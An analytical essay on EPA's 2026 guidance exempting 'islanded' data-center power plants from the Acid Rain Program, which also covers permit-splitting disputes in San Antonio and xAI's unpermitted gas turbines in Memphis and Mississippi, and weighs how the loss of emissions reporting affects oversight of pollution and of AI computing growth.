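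EPA argues that islanded plants fall outside the Acid Rain Program, which covers generators that produce electricity for sale and that a company would have had to report on a 1990 Department of Energy form. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Released Guidance Exempting “Islanded” Power Generation from Acid Rain Program* (2026) explains that the form defines an electric utility as one that mainly serves the public, so EPA concluded that a plant serving one private customer would not have had to report. EPA (2026) added in a press release that islanded plants do not sell electricity.

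In a 2026 letter, *Acid Rain Program and “Islanded” Power Generation Facilities*, Earthjustice and the Natural Resources Defense Council asked EPA to withdraw the memo. They argued that the program borrows only the word "generator" from the form and defines a utility separately, as anyone who sells electricity. They also noted that another company would own the data center in EPA's example. The plant's owner would presumably charge that company for the power, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that islanded plants sell none. EPA's point about who had to file the form is stronger, and several experts told Grist for *The rush to power data centers is weakening the Clean Air Act* that the program had never covered such plants. If they are right, the memo confirmed an existing gap.

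The exemption probably affects public data on emissions more than the emissions themselves. Gas contains little sulphur, and the program's limits on nitrogen oxides apply to coal plants, as WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026) notes. The Next Web's article therefore probably overstates the effect when it says that the plants no longer have to cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. The program does require gas plants to measure their emissions continuously and report them to EPA, which publishes the data.

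Exempt plants may avoid the Acid Rain Program's continuous monitoring requirement along with its permits and allowances, according to Thomas in *EPA Clarifies Acid Rain Program Applicability for Islanded Power Generation Facilities*. They still need other air permits, which can require continuous monitors, but federal standards for gas turbines often let an operator rely on occasional tests instead. Mindy Goldstein, an environmental law professor at Emory University, told Grist that states cannot require continuous monitoring outside the Acid Rain Program and another program that covers fewer states. That seems too strong, because the Clean Air Act generally lets states go beyond federal minimums, though some state legislatures have forbidden their agencies to do so. Some islanded plants will probably report continuously while others do not, leaving no national record that covers them all.

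That record would have been useful for overseeing AI as well as pollution. Plants in the Acid Rain Program report their hourly electricity output. When a plant serves only one data center, its output closely matches the data center's consumption, so anyone could use the hourly figures to estimate how much computing the site could do and how fast it was growing. Utilities hold similar figures for other data centers, but an islanded site has no utility, and EPA says its power plant does not have to report to the Department of Energy either.

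Politicians are encouraging companies to build more of these plants. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge commits companies to build, bring or buy their own power, and EPA presented its memo as support for the pledge. Grist reports that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, announced a moratorium on AI data centers that do not supply their own power, and that Governor Greg Abbott stopped new ones from connecting to the Texas grid. These policies may protect other customers from higher bills. They also push data centers beyond the reach of the Texas law that lets utilities disconnect them in an emergency, because a utility can't disconnect a site it doesn't serve.

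This exemption may be the easiest of these to reverse. WilmerHale warns developers that a later administration could withdraw the memo because EPA adopted it without notice and comment. The memo is also not a final decision about any particular plant, so section 1401 of BAAJA probably would not protect a developer who relied on it. The program may also apply to an islanded plant that later connects to the grid. Congress could settle the matter by requiring every large data center to report its hourly electricity use, which would be simpler than disputing a 1990 form.

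### Splitting a site into smaller permits

Islanded plants must still meet other requirements, including New Source Review. McLaughlin (2026) opens *EPA says power for data centers can sidestep pollution laws* by saying that such plants may not be subject to federal pollution laws, but EPA's decision was much narrower. A developer can, however, avoid the strictest form of New Source Review if regulators treat its equipment as several small pollution sources instead of one large one.

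On July 22, 2026, three groups gave notice that they intended to sue over two data center campuses in San Antonio, Texas. They allege that the developers divided two gas power plants and 151 backup diesel generators among several permits for minor sources. They argue that if regulators had counted everything together, the developers would have needed a major-source permit, with stronger pollution controls, more monitoring and a chance for a public hearing. The groups had to wait 60 days before suing, and EPA could block their suit by bringing its own enforcement case. WilmerHale notes that the federal government recently asked a court to dismiss another such suit as a threat to national and energy security.

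EPA has also proposed to stop requiring public notice and comment before states permit new minor sources. If it adopts that change, a developer that splits up a site could avoid the stricter controls and keep neighbours from finding out in time to object. States could still require notice under their own rules.

### xAI's turbines

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built first and got its permit later in Memphis, Tennessee, without a formal exemption. It opened a data center there in 2024 and began running gas turbines beside it without air permits. The company and the county health department held that temporary turbines did not need a permit for their first year. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. That July, the county issued a permit for 15.

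By then xAI had used the site to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. The permit could limit pollution from then on, but the county had lost the chance to delay the project when the company most needed power. Governments that plan to use permits as leverage will have little to bargain with if companies can start without them.

xAI then built a 495-megawatt power plant across the state line in Mississippi to supply a data center in Memphis. A lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, alleges that the company did not even apply for permits before building it, Grist reports. The Trump administration has defended the Memphis turbines, according to The Next Web.

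Regulators elsewhere have been quicker to object. Georgia's environmental agency recently issued violation notices to VoltaGrid, which builds private power systems, and Serverfarm, a data center company, for starting construction before they had permits for a power plant and backup generators. Georgia and Tennessee are both subject to the Clean Air Act, and neither had repealed its permit requirements. The outcomes differed because local officials read the rules differently and acted at different speeds. David Spence, who teaches energy law at the University of Texas, told Grist that politics explains much of today's leniency, and that the growth of AI would have met far more regulation in 1975. If so, some of the apparent effect of an exemption comes from the politics that produced it, and a government with different politics could enforce many of the same laws more strictly.
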